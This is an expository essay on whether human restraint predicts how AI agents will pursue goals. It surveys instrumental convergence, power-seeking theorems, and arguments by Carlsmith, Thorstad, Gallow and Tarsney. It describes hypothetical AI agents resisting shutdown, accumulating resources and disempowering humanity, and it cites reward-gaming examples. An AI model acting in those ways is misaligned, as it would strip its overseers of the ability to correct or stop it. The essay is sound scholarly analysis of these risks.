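# Whether human psychology is a valid guide to how AI agents will pursue goals

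## The question and the ideas behind it

Money and influence help with almost any goal, yet few people seek them without limit. People who study AI risk disagree about what this implies for machines. Some expect capable AI systems to gather money, computing power and control over people, because these are useful for nearly any task. Critics answer that money is just as useful to humans, who are also intelligent, and that most humans don't seek it without limit. Others reply that people hold back for human reasons, which a machine may lack. A further group thinks that design and training determine how an AI behaves, whatever people are like.

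### Agents, goals and power

The dispute is about artificial agents, which *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) describes roughly as AI systems that have goals in the outside world and beliefs about it, and that act in whatever way they believe will best achieve those goals. The standard example of an agent in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) is a human traveller who wants to get to New York, so she buys a flight, checks when it leaves and wakes early to pack. She has a model of the world that links actions to results, and she picks the actions whose results rate highly by her own criteria. A thermostat doesn't do anything close enough to this to count as an agent. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request doesn't count either, unless it produces the plan to promote some objective of its own. However, developers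 can build an agent around such a model. A user supplies an objective in ordinary language, the model develops a plan, and software carries out the plan and updates it as results come in (Tarsney, 2025).

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps with another goal. If the traveller wants to see her brother because she loves him, seeing him is a final goal and getting the plane ticket is an instrumental one. Power, in this debate, means the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, including through control of resources and of other agents. Someone with savings and loyal staff can visit New York, open a shop or fight a lawsuit, without having to decide in advance. Carlsmith suggests that "options-seeking" might mislead people less than "power-seeking" does, since it refers to keeping many outcomes possible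 and doesn't imply a desire to command others.

How an agent chooses matters as well. An expected-utility maximiser gives each possible outcome a number for how good it is, multiplies that number by the outcome's probability, adds up the results for each action and takes the action with the highest total. It prefers a coin toss for 10 or nothing to a certain 4, because 0.5 × 10 is 5. A satisficer accepts the first option that is good enough. If 4 is enough and is offered first, it takes the 4 without working out what the toss is worth. Tarsney's formal work assumes a maximiser, but Carlsmith expressly does not. He asks only for planning good enough that one can predict behaviour from it. People meet that standard much of the time, although nobody maximises expected utility in every choice.

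Two training methods are relevant to where an AI system's goals come from. Reinforcement learning makes behaviour more likely when it scores well on a reward signal. In one well-known case, developers rewarded a system in a boat-racing game for hitting green blocks along the course, and it learned to circle and hit the same blocks repeatedly instead of finishing the race. Language models begin with pretraining, in which they learn to predict a vast body of mostly human text. For example, they learn to follow "the capital of France is" with "Paris". Post-training, which often uses reinforcement learning, then trains the model towards wanted behaviour, such as answering a question when a pure text predictor might continue with more questions.

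### Instrumental convergence

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the argument its first well-known form. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. His example, which he explained in a conference talk that year, later published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), was a robot whose only goal concerns games of chess. The robot can't play chess if it is switched off, so its goal gives it a reason to stop people from unplugging it, even though nobody gave it a fear of death. The same reasoning applies to resources. The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms and could use money for chess books and tutors, as Omohundro wrote in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), and a goal that concerns only chess gives it no reason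 not to rob a bank to pay for them.

Omohundro argued that a real machine would tend to resemble this ideal calculator because inconsistent preferences are wasteful. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It could drive in circles forever, burning fuel without ending up anywhere better by its own standards, and a shrewd rival could take money from it on every lap. A system able to rewrite itself would have a reason to remove such faults, and removing them all would make it a maximiser of expected utility. The philosopher Nick Bostrom was less sure that this pressure is general. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he pointed out that an agent loses little from some incoherence, and saves effort by tolerating it, if it expects no shrewd bookmakers or has a policy of never betting. Tarsney is also sceptical of the argument.

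Most later writers quote the statement of the instrumental convergence thesis in Bostrom's paper. He wrote that some instrumental values are convergent, meaning that attaining them would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal, across a wide range of final goals and situations. He concluded from this that these values are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". His candidates were self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better cognition, better technology and more resources.

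Bostrom paired this idea with what he called the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, including counting the grains of sand on a beach. Together, the two ideas imply that one can know next to nothing about a very intelligent machine's final goal and still predict several of the goals it will pursue along the way.

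Bostrom also objected to Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests a felt urge, like a human appetite, that willpower may or may not resist. He pointed out that filing a tax return is a fairly convergent instrumental goal among people in modern societies, since it averts trouble that would interfere with most other plans, yet nobody would say that humans have a drive to file their taxes. Convergence is a claim about reasons that a competent planner can notice, so it doesn't depend on human nature and would apply even to a creature with no feelings.

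The thesis infers what agents will do from what would be useful to them, a step that Thorstad (2026) disputes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Even for perfect maximisers, the thesis may predict less than it seems to. Tarsney formalises "a wide range of final goals" by drawing an agent's utility function at random, with no outcome favoured in advance, and asks whether the agent will more likely than not pursue a given thing. He finds an element of truth in the thesis, because several versions of power meet this test. But he also proves that no such notion of power ranks all the options an agent might face. Often one option gives more power to do some things and another more power to do others, and predicting which the agent will take then requires knowing something about its final goals. The thesis predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute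 power. Few humans have ever been in that position, so everyday human behaviour is an awkward test of the thesis.

### Two objections from human behaviour

Carlsmith's version of the thesis concerns AI systems that plan, understand what they could gain from power over people, and pursue some objective their designers did not intend. He thinks we should expect such systems, by default, to seek power in unintended ways too. He presents this as an empirical claim that may have exceptions, then considers two objections based on what people are like.

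The first is that "humans don't always seem particularly 'power-seeking.'" People care a great deal about survival, food and shelter, but Carlsmith writes that many forms of power-seeking beyond these call to mind greed, a special sort of ambition, or goals that require huge amounts of resources. If only some human planners are like this, planning itself cannot be the cause. He cites the psychologist Steven Pinker, who wrote in 2018 that at least one highly advanced form of intelligence, women, had evolved without a desire for ruthless conquest.

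Carlsmith agrees with part of this. He argues that power-seeking in practice depends on how an agent's capabilities, objectives and circumstances combine, and that planning alone does not produce it. But he thinks people's usual circumstances explain much of their restraint. People have roughly the same abilities as their peers, and they are constrained by laws, social pressure, limited time and having only one body. Many ways of gaining power would also break ethical rules that they value for their own sake. Their behaviour changes when power is easier to get. For example, it makes little sense for most people to devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to collect a cheque for a billion dollars.

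The cheque example supports the point about effort well, but it supports the rest of the list less, because cashing the cheque harms nobody. A person who would cross the street for a billion dollars might refuse to cheat a pensioner for the same sum, and the example doesn't show how much ordinary restraint is moral in this way. Carlsmith does add that human power-seeking seems to him plenty dangerous even when ethics and incentives restrain it.

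The second objection is that humans, or at least some of them, do seek power, but only because evolution often selected directly for it, and AI systems will not share that history. Carlsmith cites Anthony Zador, Yann LeCun and, again, Pinker for this objection. He replies briefly that some versions of it misread the original argument, which is that AI systems will seek power because it is useful for pursuing objectives, not because humans seek it. He adds that some ways of training AI resemble evolution in various respects, such as those that set many agents to compete in one environment. He takes more seriously a stronger version of the objection, which is that human evolution involved no effort to prevent power-seeking, whereas AI developers could make that effort, and training the tendency out may not be that hard.

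Carlsmith describes the two objections as "in possible tension". One is that people mostly do not seek power, and the other is that they seek it because of evolution. These claims are easy to reconcile, since people might seek power moderately and evolution might explain the moderate amount. It is harder to reconcile what the objections imply about AI. If human ambition is no guide to AI because it evolved, then human restraint is no guide either, to the extent that it also evolved. Anyone who makes both objections has to explain why AI would share human restraint but not human ambition. There may be a good answer, but it would have to identify what causes the difference.

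### Possible, likely, and how to build it

People who cite human restraint as evidence about AI also tend to treat three separate questions as one: whether restrained intelligence is possible, whether it is likely in AI, and how to build it.

Billions of people show that exceptions to instrumental convergence are possible, at least for human-level intelligence in human surroundings. But hardly anyone denies this. *Instrumental Convergence*, an If Anyone Builds It web page that accompanies a book on the dangers of superintelligence, is among the most pessimistic works in this literature, yet it accepts that a smarter-than-human AI could care deeply about people. Omohundro argues that his proposed drives will appear unless they are explicitly counteracted, and Bostrom's conclusion is about what is likely in many agents. The existence of exceptions doesn't refute any of these positions.

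The disagreement is about how likely AI agents are to pursue goals as humans do. Billions of humans cannot count as billions of separate pieces of evidence on this, because they share one species, one evolutionary past and very nearly one brain. Bostrom asks readers to picture the space of all possible minds, with humans as a small, tight cluster inside it. Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different only because we judge by the differences found among humans; an observer with a microscope might be unable to tell whose brain was whose. But this does not show that AI systems lie far from the human cluster, because developers do not pick minds at random. How close to it their methods tend to bring AI systems is an empirical question.

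Building a restrained AI also requires knowing what produces restraint in people and whether engineers can reproduce it. *Alignment is social*, a paper on lessons from human societies for AI, describes the fundamental alignment problem of those societies as getting self-interested people to act in ways that are good for others. If societies solve this problem largely through courts, customs and reputations, then even a perfect copy of an individual human mind would leave out most of what produces restraint. However, one participant in a discussion on the forum LessWrong, prompted by a post by TurnTrout and Quinton, recalled having viewed humans as "complicated hacks" that offered little evidence about alignment.

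A writer can give different answers to these questions without contradiction. Carlsmith, for example, denies that human restraint undermines instrumental convergence, but suggests in the same passage that such restraint may point to ways of keeping control over imperfect AI systems.

### Shared causes

Reasoning from people to AI is reasoning by analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) defines an analogical argument as one that cites accepted similarities between two systems to support the conclusion that they share a further similarity. Such arguments vary in strength, and similarity alone is a poor measure of that strength because everything resembles everything else in some respect. A regularity in human behaviour is evidence about an AI to the extent that its causes in humans are also present in the AI.

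All healthy people get hungry, and this regularity is as dependable as any in psychology. It exists because human bodies burn food and because evolution built a nervous system that makes an empty stomach unpleasant. A language model has no stomach and no such history, so universal human hunger is no evidence that the model will want anything. Bostrom's comparison with aliens shows that the test comes in degrees. An intelligent alien would presumably have evolved, so it would not be surprising if it cared about food, injury or its young, and perhaps about its reputation if it belonged to a social species. An artificial mind need not care about any of these for their own sake.

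The test gives a different result for money. People want money partly because it buys what their plans require, and that reason depends mostly on the world and very little on human nature. It applies to any planner that can spend money, including a chess robot looking to hire a tutor. The web page quoted above makes a comparison with drivers, who have all sorts of destinations but almost all have to stop for fuel. The example also shows a limit of the test. When an AI lacks the cause of a human behaviour, the human case is no longer evidence about the AI, but the AI could still behave the same way for another reason. Drivers don't need to feel hungry to want petrol, and an AI without appetites could still seek electricity because its plans need it.

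Some experimental evidence suggests that agents can learn to seek control of resources because it is useful, without any human motive. Researchers at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek among movable blocks and ramps. They rewarded hiders only for staying out of sight and seekers only for seeing them. Over many games, the hiders learned to barricade rooms with blocks, the seekers learned to use ramps to get over the walls, and the hiders then learned to take the ramps first and lock them away. Carlsmith interprets this as a rudimentary discovery that resources are worth controlling. Crawford (2023), a sceptic about power-seeking AI, thinks it is weak evidence at best, because the environment was adversarial, the tools were directly useful, and the hiders did not take the ramps until the seekers had learned to use them. Both interpretations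 fit the results. Like people, the agents were in a situation where certain objects were useful, and they sought control of them only once this helped. The experiment provides no evidence about how an agent with a harmless goal and no opponent would behave.

Many human traits have several causes, and the test has to be applied to each cause separately. Bostrom notes that most people seem to value survival for its own sake, and an AI may not. But people also want to stay alive so that they can finish their projects, and that reason applies to any agent with a goal that reaches into the future. The desire for wealth is more complicated. Bostrom observes that people spend much of what they accumulate beyond their basic needs on status, mates and friends. He argues that a superintelligence with no social world to impress would still have other uses for resources, such as running faster or building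 defences, so its lack of social motives doesn't imply that it would be content with little.

The opposite mistake is to see similar behaviour and assume a similar cause. Crawford discusses a 2022 experiment in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic asked language models multiple-choice questions about wealth, survival and changes to their goals. Some models expressed a wish for such things. Crawford is unimpressed, because a system trained mostly on human text may well repeat what humans say, and its answer does not show that it would scheme to get money when given another task.

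Bostrom lists three ways to predict what a superintelligent machine will do. The first is to assume that its designers succeeded in giving it the goal they intended. The second is to look at convergent instrumental reasons, since humans and machines may pursue the same means because those means are useful for many different goals. The third is inheritance, which applies when the machine is made from a human template, for example by copying a brain in fine detail. Such a copy would keep nearly all the causes of human motivation, so psychology would be an excellent guide to its behavior, though Bostrom warns that copying or later enhancement could corrupt the original's values.

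As with ambition, human restraint is a guide to how AI agents will behave only if its causes are also present in them. Carlsmith's list of what holds people back includes peers of similar strength, the law, limited time, and moral rules that people value for their own sake. An AI system might have some of these restraints and lack others, and some already look doubtful. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues observe in *AI alignment is a human problem* that today's AI systems "remain unconstrained by the social norms and institutional structures" that act on people. If people behave well mainly because they fear other people and the law, their behaviour is weak evidence about an agent that has no reason to fear either.

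## Why most people do not seek great power, and what follows for AI

Thorstad makes the objection from human restraint more precise by separating three claims that writers on AI risk often conflate. The first two come from Bostrom's statement of the instrumental convergence thesis. Goal Realization is the claim that power and certain other things would help with a wide range of final goals, and Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to seek these things. The third, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, is the claim that they are likely to seek them to such a degree that their success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. Thorstad argues that the case for existential risk from power-seeking AI depends on Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, while many statements of instrumental convergence amount only to Goal Realization.

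### From useful to catastrophic

Goal Realization is the easiest of these claims to accept, although Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's reasoning still needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. Goal Pursuit doesn't follow from it, because an agent usually has several goals and will not always sacrifice the rest to one of them. Thorstad gives the example that money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values the welfare of others, fairness and the rule of law. He admits that he sometimes bends these scruples, but he would not abandon them for a large gain.

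Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, makes a similar point without appealing to morality. He says that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he is very unlikely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take, and he might fail. Whether it makes sense to pursue something depends on how useful it would be, what it would take to get it, and the odds of success. Some people have answered that a superintelligent agent would face much smaller drawbacks than a human does. Gallow replies that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so this answer assumes something about its desires. His reply works for drawbacks such as boredom or lost leisure, but less well for the risk of failure, which depends on the agent's ability, whatever it wants.

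Catastrophic Goal Pursuit doesn't follow from Goal Pursuit either, because agents can seek power in moderation. Thorstad, for example, hopes to receive his salary every month. Far fewer people seek great power at serious expense to others, and very few want total and permanent control over humanity. He thinks this is partly because people expect to fail, but also because most find world domination rather unappealing. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who are sympathetic to this point, compare AI systems with nation-states. A state can seek power without destroying all its competitors, because it may also place some modest value on the welfare of people in other states.

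### What the bank example assumes

Thorstad is right that neither step is automatic. But his example shows only that someone with values that compete with money can leave the money alone. Without those values, a person who was sure of getting away with it would have little reason not to rob the bank. Thorstad says that anyone predicting catastrophe has to show that AI agents will be "utterly unconcerned" with the consequences of taking power, but an agent only has to lack certain values to be unconcerned. *If Anyone Builds It* accordingly locates the danger in indifference and says that it requires no malice.

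*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that convergence scenarios tend to picture an intelligent agent as having one overriding goal that determines everything else, whereas biological intelligence has no separate value module and has to make trade-offs, compromises or partly random choices. This is a fair reason to doubt that an AI would have just one goal, but having many goals doesn't in itself protect anyone. Thorstad leaves the bank alone because some of his goals are about other people. An agent that wanted paperclips, digits of pi and a tidy warehouse would have to compromise constantly, but none of its compromises would need to take people into account.

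So the example carries over to AI only if AI agents will have goals of that kind. Thorstad addresses this question in discussing misalignment, which he treats as having goals that are undesirable from a human point of view. He expects some misalignment but thinks most of it would be harmless. An AI that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned but threaten nobody. A catastrophe would require something much worse. In his account, an agent might give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or it might care so much about some other goal that the progress it could realistically make would outweigh that harm.

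The usual evidence that training can go badly wrong comes from fairly simple systems. Researchers rewarded one agent for keeping down the number of unwatered tomatoes in view, and it learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. Another learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad answers that a system with a broad grasp of human knowledge is much less likely to make such mistakes. To illustrate, he asked the language model GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies. He then asked whether it would consider giving every living human tumours to speed up the research, a scenario he takes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The model said it would not, because its goal would be to save lives and avoid unnecessary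 harm.

This conversation is weak evidence about how AI agents will act. OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, and Thorstad himself calls it far from the best model. More importantly, he asked the model what it would do but did not observe how it acted. If Crawford is right to discount what models say about wanting wealth or survival, we must also doubt a model that says it would never hurt anyone.

The conversation also concerns moral understanding more than moral motivation. Thorstad (2024) draws this distinction in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, an earlier version of the argument. He complains that many arguments describe agents wise enough to disempower humanity but too foolish to grasp the reasons against doing so. He accepts that someone could argue that a superintelligent agent would understand those reasons and remain unmoved by them, but says that this "must be argued for,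 not assumed." That is a fair demand to make of people who predict catastrophe, but it also applies to anyone who cites human restraint as a reason for confidence. They must argue that AI agents will be motivated by moral reasons as well as able to state them.

### A theorem that leaves human nature out

Examples from human life would matter less if the structure of the world led agents to seek power, whatever they were like. Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to show something close to this in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019; conference version 2021), partly in response to researchers who suspected that the worry about power-seeking AI came from imagining AI in human terms. The paper traces the tendency to symmetries in the agent's environment, without appealing to human instincts.

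They use a simple model called a Markov decision process, in which an agent moves step by step among a finite number of states and receives a reward that depends on its current state. The reward function assigns a reward to each state and represents the agent's final goals. An optimal policy is a way of acting that collects as much reward as possible. A discount rate sets how much later rewards count compared with earlier ones.

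One of their examples has eight states. From the starting state, the agent can shut down, enter a room on the left, or enter a room on the right, and it cannot reverse any of these choices. Each room has an entrance and two further positions. In the right-hand room, the agent can stay in either position forever. In the left-hand room, it can stay in the lower position, but it has to step down from the upper one after each visit.

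A hypothetical agent is very patient and cares about only one of the five states it can keep visiting: shutdown and two positions in each of two rooms. If its favourite could be any of the five, shutdown is best in one case and a room is best in the other four. The agent usually does better by staying switched on, even though nobody has given it a wish to survive, because staying on leaves open more of the states it might want. The right-hand room also has an advantage over the left, because an agent whose favourite is the upper left position can be there only every second step.

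Following the same idea, the paper defines the power of a state as, roughly, how well an agent could do from there onwards, averaged over many possible reward functions. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. A position in the right-hand room has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers, because the agent can settle wherever the reward is higher. For a very patient agent, the lower position in the left-hand room has a power of 7/12, between the two.

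The theorem concerns what is optimal for "most" reward functions, where "most" is counted over all the ways of reshuffling any one function's rewards among the states. Suppose the agent has to choose between two regions, and the futures available in one include a relabelled copy of those available in the other, as with the two rooms. Then, under conditions that this example meets, at least as many reshufflings favour the region with more futures as favour the other. A related result for agents that maximise their long-run average reward implies that most reshufflings favour avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues apply this result to the video game Pac-Man, where most reward functions make it best to avoid being killed by the ghosts, even though most of these functions look nothing like the game's real score.

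Extrapolating from its results, "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" conjectures that very patient agents acting optimally will tend to accumulate resources, to the detriment of other agents. The paper acknowledges that its proofs cover only optimal behaviour in finite models, while real trained systems are rarely optimal, and that it offers no formal account of when a power-seeking agent will tend to disempower others.

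### What a count of possible goals can show

Thorstad accepts the mathematics but doubts that it supports Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. He objects partly that "power" in the theorem means being in a good position to achieve one's goals, which an agent that wants to benefit humanity or save the whales will also want. Avoiding shutdown is also different from wanting control over people. A tendency to avoid shutdown would help explain why an AI already set on disempowering humanity would be hard to stop, but not why an AI would set out to do so.

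He also alters the example by replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of states called Dreamland. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave, and it does only harmless things there. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reshufflings favour going there. If this count were a reliable guide to what agents do, we could easily make AI safe by teaching it about Dreamland. One could reply that an intelligent agent would see all these harmless states as much the same and value them about equally. But that reply abandons the counting method, which made shutdown look unattractive in the original example only because it was a single state. This is a good argument, because the number of states in a diagram depends on how finely somebody drew it, and an agent's preferences need not depend on that.

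Thorstad's remaining objection is the most relevant to human psychology. He imagines that he can either help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. If the two values were swapped, he would prefer to rob her. If he could also blackmail her, at −150, or murder her, at −500, he would prefer some crime under three quarters of the possible rearrangements of his values. He denies that he is lucky to have his actual values, because even with different genes and parents he could not easily have had the opposite ones, and considering more crimes doesn't make him more likely to commit one. We can therefore infer little about what an actual agent will want by counting rearrangements, unless something in that agent's history made the other arrangements real possibilities.

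Turner and colleagues concede much of this. They note that their use of "most" counts every reshuffling equally, although some may be more likely than others in practice. They also acknowledge that AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that one that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking may be hard to find. So the two sides disagree about how often designers will succeed, which the theorem cannot establish.

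The old lady example cannot settle it either. It is convincing because we know roughly how people come to prefer helping old ladies to robbing them, and that process does not involve randomly shuffling values. Thorstad applies the lesson to an AI agent that prefers shutting itself down to disempowering humanity. He argues that a superintelligent agent can reliably reach that preference even if its moral learning and training data are far from perfect. This is a claim about how AI training works, and a story about his own upbringing does not support it. Training errors may not resemble random shuffles either. A process that rewards whatever looks good to the trainer might repeatedly produce errors in the same direction, and counting reshufflings would not reveal this.

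### What follows if an AI's desires are random

Gallow grants the assumption that Thorstad attacks. Like Tarsney, he treats a superintelligent agent's desires as drawn at random, and he also assumes that how much it likes one outcome is independent of how much it likes another. In any single decision between two acts, a rational agent of this kind is equally likely to choose either, because random desires are as likely to favour one act as the other.

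With more options, or a series of decisions, he finds three biases, one of which is towards acts that leave less to chance. A gamble over many outcomes usually has a middling value because it mixes outcomes the agent would love with ones it would hate. An act with a sure outcome is therefore more often the best option, and also more often the worst. The bias can be slight. In one illustration with three acts, the agent chooses them with probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

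The agent also leans towards choices that leave it more options later. Suppose each day it can take that day's prize and end the game, or wait for the next day's prize. Only one plan takes the first prize and every other plan begins by waiting, so it will very probably wait. Finally, in many decisions it leans towards keeping its present desires, because a future self with different desires might choose against them. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes this last bias, arguing that an agent that drops a goal still pursues every goal it has left.

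Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, better technology or better cognition. The bias towards having more choices later can even work against survival. In one of his cases, an agent can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Because playing leads to more choices, an agent with random desires is, other things being equal, much more likely to play. No developer would want such an agent, so random desires have little in common with the goals of any system that someone would try to build.

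He also warns against treating "more likely" as if it meant "likely". If someone asked him for a number between one and a billion, he would be more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very unlikely to say either. Similarly, an agent could be more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening without being at all likely to exterminate humanity.

The coin-toss result is limited, however, because it only compares one complete plan with another. Thousands of plans can begin with the same step, such as getting money. Even if each of these plans were evenly matched against any single rival, most of the best plans could still begin with that step. In an online discussion of the paper, one commenter argued that most agents with random desires would value more control over the future and would therefore acquire it early. Gallow replied that he was "not at all confident" about what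 such agents would do in that decision.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) tries to avoid the difficulty by leaving out random desires. It treats the human ability to override an AI as a disadvantage to the agent whatever its goal, and derives the direction of the resulting incentive without assuming anything about how goals are distributed. But it acknowledges that the size of the incentive is an open question. Size is decisive in Thorstad's bank example, because he has some incentive to rob the bank but his other values outweigh it.

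### If success were certain

Tarsney responds to Gallow and to the 2024 version of Thorstad's paper. He says both mainly find that convergent power-seeking lacks support, and do not claim to have shown that it is false. He agrees that the existing theorems assume too much about agents' goals and situations, and he offers a more general account, in which an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes.

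In the simplest case, an agent gains new options and keeps all its old ones, so an ideal maximiser of expected utility cannot be worse off. If the gain improves its prospects in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, practically every such agent will strictly prefer it and make at least some small sacrifice or take some small risk to get it. When agents must trade one kind of power for another, those that are easy to please will mainly want the power to prevent a few terrible outcomes, while those that are hard to please will want the power to bring about a few excellent ones.

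Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, so no maximiser in his model can do better, whatever it wants. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, and he expects it to tempt most such agents unless they already have very good prospects without it or would lose a great deal by seeking it. But if AI agents live in a world with many rivals, as people do now, even the most powerful cannot hope for anything like absolute power, and seeking power carries great risks and may rule out a quiet private life. In that case, he thinks, the fact that agents with different goals can all benefit from power may do relatively little to help us predict how AI agents will behave.

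Most people have no realistic chance of gaining great power, which weakens any inference from them to an AI that could take control. They might leave great power alone because their values forbid taking it, or because they would almost certainly fail and suffer for trying. Both explanations fit the behaviour we see, so we cannot tell from it which is correct. They differ in what they predict people would do if success were assured, but hardly anyone is ever in that position. The few who have come close to absolute power are a poor sample, since most of them had to want it badly to get there. Human restraint is better evidence about AI agents that face strong rivals and uncertain odds, because they would share some of the circumstances that hold people back.

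Thorstad anticipates part of this problem by stipulating that he could get away with robbing the bank, so fear of prison cannot be what stops him. Many readers will believe him, and will believe the same of themselves. But robbing a bank would gain him far less than control over the future, and he is predicting his own behavior in a situation he has presumably never faced. His conversation with GPT-4o has the same weakness.

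His remark that most people find world domination unappealing also depends on what they imagine. If they picture a ruler's life, with its enemies, bodyguards and endless work, they are rejecting something well short of absolute power in Tarsney's sense. Absolute power would include the power to end a disease or prevent a war and then live quietly in the country. Some people would accept power on those terms. Others would still refuse it, perhaps because they distrust themselves or because they object to taking power at all, however well things turned out.

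An objection to the act of taking power is hard to fit into Tarsney's main model, which ranks final outcomes. Gallow's model can include it because it lets agents care about their choices as well as the results. If an agent cares about never having taken power, no amount of power can help it achieve that. Tarsney recognises that an agent might be averse to seeking power, perhaps strongly enough to outweigh any gain. He suggests that if we know nothing about an agent's basic preferences, we should consider such an aversion as likely as an attraction to power. We do know a good deal about people, and many of them seem to have the aversion. Thorstad's examples are good evidence that a mind can have it, but they cannot show that an AI will.

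## Limited wants: whether AI agents would stop at enough

Some people have no moral objection to great wealth or power but don't pursue it because they already have what they want. If AI agents were like that, one could give an agent a modest task and expect it to stop when it finished, even if it could easily get more money or computing power. How much human behavior supports this expectation depends on why people stop.

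### Limited wants and limited means

People have limited wants when they desire something less, or not at all, once they have a certain amount of it. They have limited means when they would like more but lack the time, energy or brainpower to pursue it. Suppose two shopkeepers both close at six, one because she has earned as much as she wants and the other because she is exhausted. They look equally unambitious, but if each had a tireless assistant who worked for free, the exhausted shopkeeper would stay open all night while the contented one would still close at six.

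A lack of brainpower, which the economist Herbert Simon called bounded rationality, limits an agent's means. As *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) summarises his idea, real agents, human or artificial, have limited information, computing resources and time, so they can't find the best course through all possible futures and have to satisfice, or settle for one that is good enough. An agent that satisfices for this reason might well prefer something better, but finding it would take too much information, computing or time.

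That kind of contentment fades when searching gets easier. Suppose a tenant scores every flat she views from 0 to 1, any score is equally likely, and each viewing takes time and trouble worth 0.02 on the same scale. Her best policy is to set a standard, r, and take the first flat that exceeds it. If she already had a flat scoring r, one more viewing would improve on it by (1 − r)²/2 on average. She should set r so that this gain equals the 0.02 she loses by viewing, which gives r = 0.8. On average she will view five flats. If a website then cuts the time and trouble of each viewing to a hundredth, her standard rises to 0.98 and she will view about fifty. She seemed easy to please before only because looking took effort. Another tenant, who cares about nothing above 0.8, would stop there however easy viewings became.

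The cognitive scientist Griffiths (2019), in *Humans*, points out that no realistic organism or machine can always take the action with the highest expected utility, because working out which action that is takes computation. He proposes a different standard, resource rationality, which an agent meets by choosing in the way that best balances expected utility against the computation required. A very capable AI that met this standard would also stop searching at some point, but perhaps much later than a person would. Griffiths gives the example of Garry Kasparov's chess games against the computer Deep Blue, in which Kasparov could evaluate maybe three moves a second and the machine something like 100,000. A short life, tiredness and a single body also limit what a person can pursue, but these limits need not apply to software that runs day and night in many copies.

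Griffiths also imagines a superintelligent system trying to infer what people want from what they do. It would have to realise that people have failed to cure cancer because they can't, not because they aren't interested. Similarly, we could wrongly conclude that the people in Carlsmith's example don't want a billion dollars because they don't try to make it, even though they would cross the street to collect it.

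Diminishing returns, where each extra unit of something is worth less than the one before, limit an agent's wants less than they may seem to. They make other goals more attractive by comparison, but the agent may never stop wanting more. If it values every doubling of its wealth equally, going from one billion dollars to two is worth as much to it as going from one million to two, and it will keep doubling its wealth as long as doing so takes little away from its other goals. How much those other goals hold it back also depends partly on its resources. A mother who wants to earn more, write a novel and see her children gives up some earnings because her time is limited. An AI that could run three copies of itself might not need that compromise, although its goals could still compete for money or electricity.

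### How much money people say they want

Researchers can separate people's wants from their means by asking what they would choose if nothing stood in their way. Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, did this for money. They asked 7,860 people in 42 community samples across six continents to imagine their absolutely ideal life and say how much money they would need for it, ignoring any practical difficulty in getting it. The question appears in *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, an article for general readers from CUSP, a British research centre on sustainable prosperity. The possible answers ranged from $10,000 to $100 billion, the highest of which would have made the person the richest in the world at the time.

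In 86 per cent of the countries surveyed, most people thought they could have their ideal life with $10 million or less. In some countries, $1 million or less was enough for most. Fewer than a quarter of all respondents chose $100 billion. Bain and Bongiorno treat wanting as much money as possible as a sign of unlimited wants. The share of people who wanted this ranged from 8 to 39 per cent across countries. They tended to be younger, to live in cities and to value power, success and independence.

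This is good evidence against the claim, common in economics, that human wants are unlimited by nature, but much weaker evidence about what people do when they have enough. Few people ever have $10 million, so someone who would be content with that sum and someone who would never be content may both spend their working lives trying to earn more. Those who reach the sum may find that they still want more. Bain (2022) remarks in *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?* that even very rich people seem to go on wanting more.

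Some economists raised a related objection to the survey, citing papers by Richard Easterlin and colleagues as evidence that human wants are insatiable, meaning that new wants always replace satisfied ones. If so, people who now say $10 million would be enough would later want more. Those papers drew on a large American study that ran from 1975 to 1991. In *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, Bain and Bongiorno reply that the papers used highly selective subsets of the data, and they analyse the full set of 11,865 people.

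In the 33-country survey, whether people's ideals were limited or unlimited was unrelated to their country's economic development. If wants simply grew with income, we would expect people in richer countries to want more. But the survey compared countries and didn't follow people as they got richer, and both sets of data record what people say they want, not whether they stop once they have it.

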